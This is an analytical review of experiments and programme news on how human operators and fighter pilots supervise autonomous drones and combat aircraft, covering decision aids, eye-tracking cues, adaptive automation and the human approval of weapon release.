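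Active support, which was meant to direct attention, produced the worst scores in the busier session. Participants could ask their superiors to postpone a strike, and approval was almost certain if they asked 15 minutes ahead but impossible just before the deadline. The software highlighted periods when several aircraft would need the participant at once. Its predictions for the next five minutes were much more reliable than those for 10 to 15 minutes ahead, but busy participants treated them as equally likely. They kept trying to smooth out the future schedule and neglected aircraft that needed help immediately. Following a suggestion could also create a new conflict later.

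People with passive support had the same timeline without the predictions and did better, so the predictions or suggestions probably caused the worse performance. This is not certain, because each group had three people and the overall effect of support on scores was only marginally reliable (p = 0.076). If it is right, the highlighting drew attention to the wrong problem.

Which problems an overloaded operator works on can make a large difference, so good advice may include what to ignore. One overloaded participant concentrated on two aircraft at a time and missed three targets. Another tried to manage all four, left one circling for nearly five minutes before noticing it, missed six targets and sent an aircraft through a threat area.

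Participants destroyed seven wrong targets in the busier session and one in the quieter session. Chat messages sometimes removed a target from the orders, and the participant then had to prevent the attack. Mitchell and colleagues report that management by exception did best on several measures but led to more attacks on friendly targets. They and other researchers use the term "automation bias" for excessive trust in a computer's decisions.

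The evidence for that explanation is weak. The number of wrong targets did not differ reliably between the kinds of support, and participants with manual support also made more of these errors than those with passive or active support. The manual group fired every weapon themselves, so they cannot have relied on software to do it correctly. Missed or forgotten chat messages could explain the errors in both groups.

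### Consent, exception and mixed levels

US Air Force researchers compared three ways of controlling up to four simulated aircraft: manual control, management by consent and management by exception. According to Cummings and Mitchell, the first study (Ruff, Narayanan and Draper, 2002) found that performance and situation awareness were best with management by consent. A second study, from 2004, found no difference.

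Cummings and Mitchell regard their active support as the closest match to management by consent, yet it did worst. However, active support proposed changes to a schedule many minutes ahead, while an operator under management by consent may only have to approve the next action. They also point out that the Air Force studies set one level of automation for flying, navigation and payload together, so readers cannot tell from the results which of these tasks benefited.

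Later Air Force experiments varied the automation of individual tasks. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) describes one in which people supervised one aircraft or three. Participants took longer to choose new routes when the software did more of the work, because they checked its imperfect recommendations. An aid that ranks alerts could likewise slow an operator who does not trust its ranking.

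In another experiment, people assigned new photography tasks to aircraft and then rerouted the aircraft. They did both jobs faster when the two were automated to a similar degree than when one was highly automated and the other was not. Matched levels also gave better results in a follow-up experiment with a heavier workload. Ruff and Calhoun attribute the difference to people losing track of which steps the software was handling. Software that changes its level of help during a mission could cause the same confusion, even if each change makes sense by itself.

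They also describe an aid for reorientation, a burden that Cummings and Mitchell could not isolate. When the operator switched from one aircraft's camera to another's, the picture pulled back to a computer-generated overhead view and then flew in to the new scene. The fully automatic version took seven and a half seconds, but this kind of transition still helped people decide where to point the second camera. The results favoured letting the operator control the overhead part, although a longer automatic pause might have worked as well.

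### Computing where attention should go

Software could calculate which of several competing tasks the operator should do. Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011), in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control*, tried this with simulated ground robots that searched a building for tokens. The operator assigned destinations, changed routes and helped each robot pick up its token by finding a city on a map. The score after eight minutes was the number of tokens collected minus the number of robots still in the building.

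In a first experiment with 16 people, scores were highest with four to six robots and fell with eight. Only three participants left some of the eight unused, though all were free to. The others tended to send in more robots than they could get out in time, then spent the last minute trying to rescue them.

The researchers used these results to build a model with four parts:

- how a robot's state changes while the operator attends to it;
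- how its state changes while the operator ignores it;
- how long the operator takes to choose the next robot;
- which robot the operator chooses.

They then kept the first three parts the same, replaced the choices with a schedule and simulated the mission again. For each minute, the schedule ranked the four robot states that might need attention, such as waiting for a destination. Four states can be ranked in 24 ways, so an eight-minute mission has 24⁸, or about 110 billion, possible schedules. The researchers searched these with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly kept the best schedules and altered or combined others.

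Under the best schedule found, sending robots into the building was no longer a priority in the last three minutes. The model predicted that with eight robots, this schedule would raise the average score by almost three points, with at least one more token collected and fewer than half as many robots lost.

Twelve other people then tested the schedule with eight robots. Each used all three versions below.

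| | Manual | Guided | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the next robot | Participant | Participant, with suggestions highlighted | Software |
| Choices that matched the schedule | About 50% | About 60% | Over 95% |
| Extra time per interaction, compared with manual | – | 0.6 s | 1.6 s |

The scores did not differ reliably (p = 0.609), and the average was lowest with the automatic version. The published test seems to treat the 36 missions as if a different person had completed each one, which makes a difference harder to detect. Even so, the scores show no sign of the large gain that the model predicted.

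One reason was that people needed longer to understand a robot's situation when they had not chosen the robot themselves. In the model, changing the order of the tasks did not affect how long each one took. When the researchers put in the longer times, the model's predictions fell within the margin of error. The model could therefore describe how people performed after the change, but it had not predicted how the change would affect them.

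A computer upgrade between the experiments also inadvertently upset the predictions, because the new mouse wheel was more sensitive and cut the average map search from 20 seconds to 15. A software update or a new operator might have a similar effect with a real aircraft.

Participants rated their workload lowest with the automatic version, but eight of the twelve liked it least, and eight liked the guided version best. Three-quarters thought the recommendations were not ideal or not important, although several said the highlighting had drawn their attention to a robot they might otherwise have missed. Crandall and colleagues concluded that such models should guide operators instead of dictating to them. Their evidence is mainly participants' preferences and the failure of the automatic version, since the guided version did not reliably raise scores either.

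### Following the operator's eyes

The schedule did not account for what an operator had already seen. A system could use an eye tracker to find this out and base decisions about alerts on it, which would be a form of mediated interruption.

*Adaptive Ground Control System of Multiple-UAV Operators in a Simulated Environment* (Lim, Choi and Yang, 2019) tested a Korean ground station with 30 volunteers recruited at a university. Each volunteer supervised six simulated aircraft for ten minutes with an ordinary station and ten with an adaptive one. The aircraft flew by themselves. When one entered a target area, the volunteer searched a photograph for a target and pressed a button to report it, attack it or move on. There were 170 of these tasks.

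The adaptive station turned an aircraft's time bar red when five seconds or less remained, coloured the aircraft's control panel to match and displayed the remaining time on the panel. It also recommended which aircraft to attend to first, based on the time left, the volunteer's usual speed and where the volunteer was looking. The other three features did not use gaze.

The order in which a volunteer handles tasks can matter a lot. Suppose each task takes three seconds, and one aircraft has four seconds left while another has seven. The volunteer can finish both tasks by starting with the four-second aircraft, but will lose one by starting with the other.

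| Measure | Ordinary station | Adaptive station |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 3.20 s | 2.93 s |
| Tasks completed | 95.4% | 97.3% |
| Tasks completed correctly | 88.4% | 90.4% |
| Pupil diameter | 4.32 mm | 4.18 mm |
| Time spent blinking | 7.6% | 6.8% (not significant) |
| Time with gaze fixed | 69.4% | 69.2% (not significant) |

The gains were reliable but small. Two percentage points is about three more tasks out of 170. The researchers took the smaller pupils as a sign of lower workload, but pupils also shrink in brighter light, and the adaptive station changed the colours on the screen. The volunteers' eyes also moved faster with the adaptive station, although the researchers had expected lower workload to slow them.

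The experiment also cannot show how much the gaze measurement contributed, because everyone who used the adaptive station had all four features. Volunteers rated the coloured panels most helpful and the gaze-based recommendation third of the four. According to the description of the procedure, everyone used the ordinary station first, but according to the results section, the order was random. If everyone did use the ordinary station first, practice could explain some or all of the gain.

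A more recent experiment used gaze to decide whether a cue was needed. *Eyes on the Mission* (Jei, Demir and Sasangohar, 2026) tested 25 students, most with military training, as commanders protecting a convoy with three simulated drone operators. The task was a version of one that other researchers had used to test timelines for recovering from interruptions. An eye tracker measured where the students looked on the main map display. If a student did not look at an important change within three seconds, the system displayed a message, changed a colour or made a box blink. It showed nothing if the student was already looking at the right area.

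Each student completed one mission with the cues and one without. A score out of 100 combined the convoy's remaining health, the time taken and the late strikes that the student reported. Overall, scores were reliably higher with the cues (p = 0.013), but the result depended on the order of the missions. Students who started without cues improved greatly when they got them (p < 0.001), while those who started with cues did about equally well in both missions (p = 0.770).

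Practice could produce this pattern even if the cues helped everyone. Suppose the cues add *a* points and a second mission adds *b* points through practice. The advantage of the mission with cues is then

a + b for students who had the cues second

a − b for students who had them first

If the benefit of the cues (*a*) and the gain from practice (*b*) are about equal, they cancel out in the group that had the cues first. Averaging the two groups removes *b*, so the overall difference is some evidence that the cues worked. But this assumes that both groups gained equally from practice, and students who started with cues might have learned habits they kept afterwards. Jei and colleagues recommend a further test in which each person uses only one version.

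The cues made no statistically significant difference to how soon students made their first decision after returning from an interruption. The median for complex decisions was 7 seconds with cues and 11 without, and for simple decisions it was 5 seconds with cues and 4 without.

According to the researchers, 88 per cent of the students did not notice the cues. This suggests that the cues were not annoying, but it makes the improvement harder to explain. Jei and colleagues suggest that information can influence people's decisions without their awareness. Some students may also have seen the messages without recognising them as a special feature, since several described using messages about destroyed drones to plan their next move.

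This system resembles the chime proposed earlier, which would sound only after an operator had looked away for a set time, but a missed event triggered the students' cues. The missions were busy and the session lasted only about three hours, including training, so the experiment did not test whether such cues would help someone bored after hours of quiet watching.

### Handing tasks to the automation

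Software can also relieve an overloaded operator by taking over a task, an approach called adaptive automation. The operator then has less to do but must keep track of which tasks the software is doing. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of these handoffs with 24 US Army aviators, who averaged about 2,600 flight hours.

The aviators did four tasks at once in a simple simulator. They pressed buttons when lights came on, retuned a radio when they heard their call sign, kept a moving circle on a target with a joystick and balanced the fuel in two tanks. The software estimated their workload over the past ten seconds and predicted it for the next five. When the estimated workload was too high, the software could automate the task expected to reduce it most, and when it was too low, the software could return a task to the aviator.

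These estimates were based on the tasks in progress. The researchers used IMPRINT, the Army's workload model, to score 192 combinations of tasks in advance. They did not use measurements of the aviator because signals such as heart rate are too noisy and vary too much between people to control automation reliably. The same software had wrongly predicted that an alarm would help the Illinois pilots find more bunkers, so its estimates here may also be wrong.

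Each aviator tried four versions, which differed in the type of handoff and display. With a voluntary handoff, the software recommended automating a task and left the decision to the aviator, much as in management by consent. With a forced handoff, it took over the task by itself. A transparent display showed what the automation was doing and why, while an opaque one showed less.

Transparency increased workload (p = 0.002), although the researchers had expected it to do the opposite, and made the aviators less efficient at multitasking and monitoring. Aviators with the opaque display also better understood the situation and what would happen next (p = 0.005). Transparency alone did not reliably increase trust (p = 0.098). The explanations probably gave the aviators more to read when they already had four tasks to do.

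Voluntary handoffs preserved the aviators' understanding of the situation much better than forced ones (p < 0.001) and improved their trust in the automation (p = 0.002). Voluntary handoffs with an opaque display worked best, and forced handoffs with a transparent display worked worst. Vogl and colleagues recommend voluntary handoffs with an opaque display as the default, with explanations available on demand or in selected phases of flight.

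Their advice about explanations may not suit every part of a combat mission. An operator on a quiet patrol has time to read why the software recommends a route change, and reading it might relieve boredom. The case for showing less is stronger during an attack, when the operator is as busy as these aviators were.

Voluntary handoffs, however, can fail because an operator who is asleep or absorbed in another task may not answer. Vogl and colleagues cite an argument for keeping forced handoffs as a backup. The software could ask first and take over only when the safe delay has run out. This would have to be limited to tasks such as flying clear of terrain, and the software must not treat silence as permission to release a weapon.

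### When the system directs attention wrongly

A serious objection to all these systems is that they can send the operator's attention to the wrong place and add interruptions of their own. The MIT strike experiment is the most direct evidence that they can misdirect attention. Crandall's automatic version is weaker evidence, because that version slowed people without reliably lowering their scores.

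An eye tracker can also make both kinds of error that an alert can. It may cue an operator who already knows about an event, perhaps from the radio, or who has decided to finish something more urgent. In an invented example, the system cues the operator about any important change he or she hasn't looked at within three seconds. Of 100 important changes during a watch, the operator overlooks 10 and knows about another 20 without having looked at them in time. The system gives 30 cues, of which only 10 are useful.

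If each cue takes five seconds of attention from other work, the 30 cues take 150 seconds in total. To make up for this, each useful cue must save more than 15 seconds of waiting, assuming that a second of waiting does as much harm as a second of interruption. A cue can easily save that much when it points to an engine fault that might otherwise go unnoticed for minutes, but is unlikely to when it points to a routine message that the operator would have read soon anyway.

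The opposite error is to withhold a cue because the operator has looked in the right direction. People can look at a change without taking it in, or take it in and misjudge it, as the Predator crew over Uruzgan seem to have done when they read the message about a child and doubted it. An eye tracker would have recorded that message as seen. Gaze tracking can therefore help with events the operator has not looked at, but it does little to prevent the operator from misunderstanding what they have seen.

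The experiments provide limited evidence about the harm from added interruptions. Jei's students did not report annoyance, and their scores improved overall, so the cues probably did not disrupt the main task much. But those cues were faint, which makes cues easier to tolerate but also easier to miss. They also appeared only on the main map display, so a commander looking at another screen might not see them. For that reason, the researchers are testing sounds, which would reach the operator more reliably but also interrupt more.

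Leaving the final choice to the operator limits the damage from bad advice, as long as there is time to reject it. The operator still has to consider the advice, though, and doing so slowed people in the Air Force routing experiment. Checking the operator's gaze also adds a delay, so a three-second check makes sense only for events that can wait.

The eye tracker can fail too. Jei and colleagues could not calibrate it properly for two of their 25 students and had to discard those students' missions with cues. If the system gives no cues when it loses track of the operator's eyes, the operator may not notice the failure, as with a broken alarm.

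## Fighter pilots supervising autonomous aircraft

Operators on the ground can usually put other work aside when an alert sounds, but a fighter pilot supervising unmanned combat aircraft must also keep flying the fighter. The US Air Force wants its pilots to do both under its Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, which is building autonomous jets (CCAs) to accompany crewed fighters.

Boredom is less of a problem for these pilots than for a Reaper crew, at least once the fighting starts. But a CCA's alerts compete with the fighter's own warnings, its radar and its radio, and the enemy may be shooting at the pilot. The pilot of a single-seat fighter also cannot swap with a colleague, as Reaper pilots can. Pilots call being overwhelmed by incoming data "helmet fire", and Aerospace Testing International describes it as a concern in today's most advanced fighters.

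### The programme in December 2026

Two types of CCA are flying, the YFQ-42A Vengeance from General Atomics and the YFQ-44A Fury from Anduril. Each has fired an air-to-air missile at a digital target over the Mojave Desert, the Fury in July 2026 and the Vengeance in November. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026), both companies won production contracts in June, and the Air Force aims to buy more than 150 aircraft before the end of the decade. Its longer-term goal is 500 combat-ready CCAs by 2032 and 1,000 in all. No CCA has yet entered operational service.

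In October 2026, the pilot of an F-22 fighter directed a Fury in flight. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the pilot gave high-level directives, which the Fury's software interpreted and carried out as manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* notes that the Air Force did not disclose the manoeuvres or the tasks. With one pilot directing one CCA, the flight matches the case of one operator with one combat aircraft, except that the pilot was also flying the F-22. The flight showed that a pilot could command a CCA this way, but not how much attention it took.

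In early December, two aircraft of each type flew from Nevada to Florida for Emerald Flag, their first exercise as part of a large force. Trevithick and Altman (2026), in *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise*, quote Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, whose unit is working out how to use CCAs. He expected the exercise to build pilots' trust and to answer basic technical questions, such as whether the button for designating a target works.

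### From a tablet to the fighter's own software

The clearest accounts of the pilot's controls come from two earlier flights with a stand-in, General Atomics' MQ-20 Avenger. In October 2025, an F-22 pilot directed the Avenger from a tablet in the cockpit, according to FlightGlobal's *F-22 successfully controls uncrewed MQ-20 in demonstration flight*. In February 2026, government autonomy software running on the F-22 itself and a new pilot interface replaced that arrangement. A General Atomics executive admitted that it is very hard to manage a tablet while flying a jet and operating its weapons, according to SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots In US Air Force*.

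US Army helicopter pilots have a similar problem. Major General Cain Baker, who commands the Army's aviation centre, said in October 2026 that putting several tablets and data feeds in one cockpit was the wrong approach. In Defense Daily's *U.S. Army Aviation Center of Excellence Wants Recon Drones With Multiple Sensors*, he recalls that the crew of the scout helicopter ahead of him did not call "every two seconds". He wants drones to avoid threats by themselves, without referring every sighting to the cockpit.

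The U.S. Air Force also plans to divide supervision among several people. According to its official slides, *Collaborative Combat Aircraft*, CCAs are "battle managed" in teams instead of flown, through "intent-based commands and monitoring". Maintenance staff launch them, air traffic control or the autonomy software handles them near the airfield, command centres track the fleet, and several kinds of platform can direct them in combat.

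This arrangement could spare the fighter pilot many routine alerts, because someone else could watch a CCA's fuel on the way to the battle. But a pilot who takes over a CCA has to learn what it is doing while still flying the fighter. Handovers can also be dangerous, and the Nogales crash began with one.

Cantwell (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Air Force's Robot Wingmen*, reports from an Air Force panel that pilots at first demanded as much information and detailed control as possible. After seeing the software behave as expected many times, especially in simulators, they asked for less data, which the panel said reduced the burden on them.

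Asking for less data means relying more on the software. That makes sense if the software keeps behaving the same way, but the panel also described a plan to fly, criticise the software and return the next day with an improved version. A pilot who has learned when it is safe to look away from one version may have to learn this again with the next. The Air Force separates mission software from the safety-critical software that keeps the aircraft flying. A mission software update should therefore not affect basic flight control, but it could still change which way a CCA turns when a threat appears.

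### Who decides to fire

US policy does not fully settle whether a person must approve each shot. The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, required that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it did not set one level for every weapon. A test pilot who has worked on CCAs writes in War on the Rocks' *A Rulebook for Surprises* that the directive technically covers them.

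The test pilot expects that software could one day control a CCA from engine start until return to base, "except for target selection and weapon employment". In December 2024, General David Allvin, then the Air Force's chief of staff, similarly argued against a force of drones that choose their own targets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF Leaders See ‘Human-Machine Teams’—Not Robots—as Future of Airpower*. NDTV's *US Air Force Warns AI-Powered Robot Fighters Could Surpass Human Pilots* reports that officials expect CCAs to become more independent after an initial period under pilots' supervision, but that independence need not include decisions to fire.

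Keeping those two decisions with a person is a man-in-the-loop arrangement. Each time a CCA finds a possible target, someone has to stop what they are doing, judge the evidence and answer. If that person is the fighter pilot, the quality of the decision depends on how well the pilot can judge a target while flying.

### Judging a drone's proposals at low level

In a French experiment, 40 military aircrew members flew a low route over terrain for 15 minutes in a virtual-reality fighter cockpit (Hurault, Jarry and colleagues, 2026, *Cognitive Reinforcement for Aircrew Coordination With Autonomous Collaborative Platforms in Next-Generation Fighters*). Every 90 seconds, a sound and a yellow flash announced a request from a drone. The screen then showed a target, a reference point and a statement about where one lay relative to the other. Participants had up to ten seconds to say whether the statement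 was correct.

After the first flight, 18 participants practised the judgement 160 times at an ordinary computer, without flying, and received feedback after each answer. The other 22 did not practise. Everyone flew again the next day.

| | Wrong answers, first flight | Second flight | Response time, first flight | Second flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practised between flights | 48% | 25% | 7.5 s | 6.0 s |
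| No practice | 51% | 43% | 7.9 s | 7.1 s |

Half of the statements were correct, so guessing would have produced about 50 per cent wrong answers. On the first flight, the participants did about as well as guessing, although they took more than three-quarters of the time allowed. Practice halved the errors to one answer in four.

The task tested spatial judgement, and a real pilot would have other evidence about whether to attack. But it resembles the compass judgements that many drone pilots got wrong in the work the Illinois researchers cited. The result also shows that requiring a person's approval does not guarantee good judgement. If a pilot approves proposals no more accurately than chance, the approval step adds delay and little protection.

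Answering the requests took little time. Ten answers averaging 7.7 seconds each took 77 seconds, or about 9 per cent of the flight. If, hypothetically, four drones each made requests at that rate, one would arrive every 22.5 seconds on average, and answering them would take 34 per cent of the pilot's time. Two requests could also arrive together, and the second might expire before the pilot had answered the first.

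Participants' ratings of their workload fell by similar amounts with and without practice, so those ratings alone would not have shown the improvement in their judgement. Hurault and colleagues measured participants' answers, response speed and workload, but did not report how well participants flew. Those who answered faster may have had more attention left for the terrain, or may have answered faster by giving the terrain less attention.

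### The cost to formation flying

In an experiment at the US Naval Postgraduate School, *Effects of UAV Supervisory Control on F-18 Formation Flight Performance* (McMullen and Grass, 2013) measured how well 34 military fighter aviators flew F-18 simulators. Each flew three five-minute sessions in close formation behind another aircraft: one with no other task, one while using a camera pod to find and attack a target, and one while supervising drones.

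The aviator did the drone task on a tablet hung on the left rail of the canopy. The aviator sent reconnaissance drones to four sites, zoomed in on the pictures they returned and marked each site as safe or a threat. One picture showed two missile launchers. The aviator then assigned attack drones to destroy them, lost the first ones to enemy fire, sent more and checked the damage. This was supervisory control because the drones flew themselves, and each picture stayed available until the aviator dealt with it.

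Both extra tasks reliably made the following distance longer on average and more variable. The drone task was significantly harder than the camera task, which fighter crews already do. Aviators with more flight hours did not fly reliably better during the drone task.

Each of the 34 people flew all three sessions, so the experiment had a good chance of detecting even a moderate loss. Practice is unlikely to explain the loss, because if the session without an extra task came first, as the description suggests, practice would have improved the later sessions and hidden some of it.

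A greater following distance is not necessarily dangerous. Some aviators may have dropped back deliberately to give themselves more room while they looked at the tablet, which would sensibly protect the more important task. Greater variability is less likely to have been deliberate. It suggests the aviators let their position drift while they worked on the tablet and then corrected it.

Close formation is also a severe test because the pilot holds position by watching the other aircraft, and any glance at a tablet takes the eyes off it. A pilot cruising far from other aircraft could look away for longer, but one avoiding a missile could not, and would have to respond immediately, whereas the drones' pictures could be left until later. The loss in combat could therefore differ greatly from the loss in formation, but the experiment is good evidence that supervising drones can interfere with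 flying even when the drones need no steering.

### An autopilot for the pilot's own fighter

One remedy is to automate the fighter as well. A tactical autopilot flies the aircraft through combat manoeuvres while the pilot, still aboard, does other work. The pilot then has to divide attention between that work and checking that the autopilot is flying safely. Operators of unmanned aircraft face the same conflict, but here a missed error could kill the pilot.

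Researchers at the University of Iowa have studied this arrangement for several years. Thompson (2022), in *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft*, tried to identify which phases of combat manoeuvring raise or lower the pilot's workload, looking at factors such as the distance between the aircraft and their relative positions. If such phases are predictable, software could hold routine messages until an easier phase. This form of mediated interruption would not depend on counting the pilot's button presses.

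*Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026) later tested a system for directing the pilot's attention. Pilots rode through live combat manoeuvres while the researchers simulated an autonomous agent controlling the aircraft. The pilots did combat tasks that didn't involve flying, with and without the attention system. The researchers recorded the pilots' gaze, head movements, workload, trust and performance. With the system, pilots performed better overall, trusted the autonomy more and had a lower workload.

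This is among the most relevant evidence for the programme's case because the pilots were in real aircraft under the physical strain of manoeuvring. It also supports the use of eye-tracking aids in ground stations. But higher trust is an improvement only if the pilots had trusted the autopilot too little. They would also do better on their other tasks and find the work easier if the system had merely led them to watch the autopilot less. To rule this out, an experiment would have to include autopilot errors and measure how many the pilots caught and how quickly.

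The same Iowa laboratory worked with Lockheed Martin on a different arrangement, in which the supervisor did not have to fly. In the last of their 2024 flights, artificial intelligence flew two L-29 jets against simulated opponents. A battle manager sat in the rear seat of a third jet, piloted by someone else, and chose targets for the two AI-flown jets on a touchscreen, one command at a time.

Aerospace Testing International reports that trials in 2023 showed that fighter pilots' workload fell. But the battle manager in those trials was a scripted virtual fighter, so there was no human supervisor whose workload could fall. The 2024 arrangement would suit a two-seat fighter, but the Air Force has chosen the single-seat F-22 as the first fighter to work with CCAs.

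### Errors and good surprises

A supervisor also has to recognise when the autonomy has made a mistake. This is fairly easy with a conventional autopilot, which should do only what its rules specify. The software in a CCA can find solutions that nobody anticipated, so an unexpected turn may be a mistake or a good solution.

In War on the Rocks, the test pilot describes the software's first live flight on a CCA. The software had to hold a given altitude and speed inside an area on a map and choose which way to turn. When it turned inappropriately, the test pilot sent the aircraft onto a heading the team had planned in advance. The task was simple, and an expert was on call to help. A fighter pilot in combat would have to judge more complicated behaviour in less time.

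Signal detection theory explains why faults are harder to spot when an aircraft's normal behaviour varies more. Normal and faulty behaviour then overlap more, which lowers the supervisor's sensitivity, d′. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a fault turns an aircraft 10 degrees away from the heading the pilot expects. Then d′ is 10/2 = 5 for a conventional autopilot whose normal headings have a standard deviation of 2 degrees, but 10/10 = 1 for a more inventive system whose normal headings have a standard deviation of 10 degrees.

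A pilot who intervenes whenever the difference exceeds 5 degrees would misjudge 0.6 per cent of cases with the first system and 31 per cent with the second, assuming headings follow normal distributions of equal spread. Looking more often would not solve this, because the pilot would see the same ambiguous evidence. An explanation of why the aircraft turned might solve it, but reading one takes time, and explanations increased the workload of the busy Army aviators in the study of adaptive automation.

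The test pilot proposes a manual that would classify tasks by their difficulty for the software rather than for a person, and would count the operator's available attention as a risk factor. Under such a manual, the Air Force might allow a CCA more freedom in a large, empty area than near other aircraft, where a pilot has only seconds to decide whether a turn is clever or a mistake.

### Four wingmen, or seven

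Several recent experiments put pilots in charge of more than one aircraft. Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, tested 28 people, half of them military pilots and half with almost no flying experience. In four missions of up to 15 minutes, each person flew an F-16 simulator and used a tablet to direct four CCAs against enemy air defences.

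Each mission contained five possible targets, some of them decoys. The CCAs combined their sensor data into a confidence score for each one, and the participant was to treat a score above 80 per cent as a recommendation to attack. The scores were sometimes misleading, but the participant could check the individual sensors' data. In two missions, some fishing boats turned hostile, and the participant had to steer the F-16 around them.

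Scielzo and Lin found that a simple trust rating, which participants entered on the tablet during the mission, was a useful indicator of how they treated the recommendations. The rating scale blinked if a participant had not entered a rating for 45 seconds, which could happen up to 20 times in a full mission. These prompts were unrelated to the enemy, so measuring trust this often is itself a small interruption.

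The experiment was not designed to measure the burden of supervision. Every mission included the four CCAs, so participants never flew without supervising them. The CCAs' advice was also more accurate in the missions with hostile boats (seven of the ten possible targets) than in those without (two of ten). Comparing the busy and quiet missions would therefore also compare good advice with bad, and the good advice could make the busy missions look easier than they were.

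In a German simulator experiment, Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte (2025) tested whether five professional military helicopter pilots knew where their drones were (*Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness*). The pilots gave the drones tasks on a touchscreen map but did not fly. From time to time, they received a text message instructing them to look at a particular drone, and an eye tracker recorded how long their gaze took to reach it.

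| Drones | Responses | Median time | Average time | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 0.48 s | 0.74 s | 0.66 s |
| 3 | 7 | 0.80 s | 0.83 s | 0.23 s |
| 4 | 6 | 0.54 s | 0.68 s | 0.40 s |
| 6 | 16 | 0.75 s | 1.00 s | 0.75 s |
| 7 | 14 | 0.67 s | 0.96 s | 0.71 s |

The figures do not establish Shillig and colleagues' conclusion that pilots lost track of the drones' positions once they had more than two. None of the differences was statistically significant, and the median with four drones was close to the median with two. With five pilots, the experiment could reliably detect only a very large effect, of about 1.7 standard deviations. The number of drones also rose during the session, so practice may have offset some of the difficulty. The table lists 59 responses, although eight requests to each of five pilots would produce 40, and the researchers do not explain the discrepancy.

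The pilots' mistakes may be more useful than the times. When pilots confused two drones, they tended to look first at the one they had dealt with most recently. After answering an alert from one CCA, a pilot might therefore look in the wrong place when the next alert concerned another. An alert that marked the aircraft's position on the map would avoid the search, which usually lasted less than a second in this experiment. Saving that time would make little difference for a fuel warning but could matter in a close encounter.

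### Does autonomy free attention?

Supporters of CCAs argue that autonomy lets pilots concentrate on tactics, and that simulated battles show the benefit. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, said in July 2026 that pilots with CCAs were soundly beating pilots without them and losing no crewed fighters. C4ISRNET's *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (2026) quotes him but gives no scores or number of battles. Even if he is right, the side with CCAs has more aircraft and missiles, which could make up for its pilots overlooking alerts or flying less well.

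Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition official, has also warned about overload. He said on 1 December 2026 that a "massive cognitive load" was already overwhelming operators, though he was speaking generally and not only about CCAs. *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that he also said the Air Force will have to make a very complex battle simple for the person who decides what to shoot. He was stating a goal for the interface, not describing an existing one.

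Part of the disagreement comes from using different baselines. Supervising a drone that flies itself almost certainly frees attention compared with steering it by hand, as the autopilot did in the Illinois simulator, but it is an extra task compared with flying a fighter alone. The formation experiment tested the effect of adding that task, and pilots flew worse with it. The measurements therefore support the human-factors case for pilots who already have a fighter to fly.

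The Iowa results suggest a way to recover some of the lost attention, but they come from pilots whose own aircraft appeared to fly itself. Adding CCAs to such a fighter would leave the pilot better off only if

attention freed by the tactical autopilot > attention needed to check it + attention needed for the CCAs

In a hypothetical example, if flying by hand takes 40 per cent of the pilot's attention and checking the autopilot takes 10 per cent, switching to the autopilot frees 30 per cent. If each CCA needs 9 per cent, the share of time that the French participants spent answering one drone, three CCAs would take 27 per cent and four would take 36. The pilot could then supervise three CCAs, but not four, without being busier than before. Any attention needed to watch the CCAs between requests would reduce that number.

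No experiment described here measures flying performance, speed of response to alerts and the share of the software's errors caught in the same pilots. A direct test would measure all three while each pilot flew the same mission alone, with CCAs, and with both CCAs and a tactical autopilot. To detect a moderate difference between two of these conditions, it would need about as many pilots as the Naval Postgraduate School recruited. The F-16 experiment, with 14 pilots, could reliably detect only a large difference.
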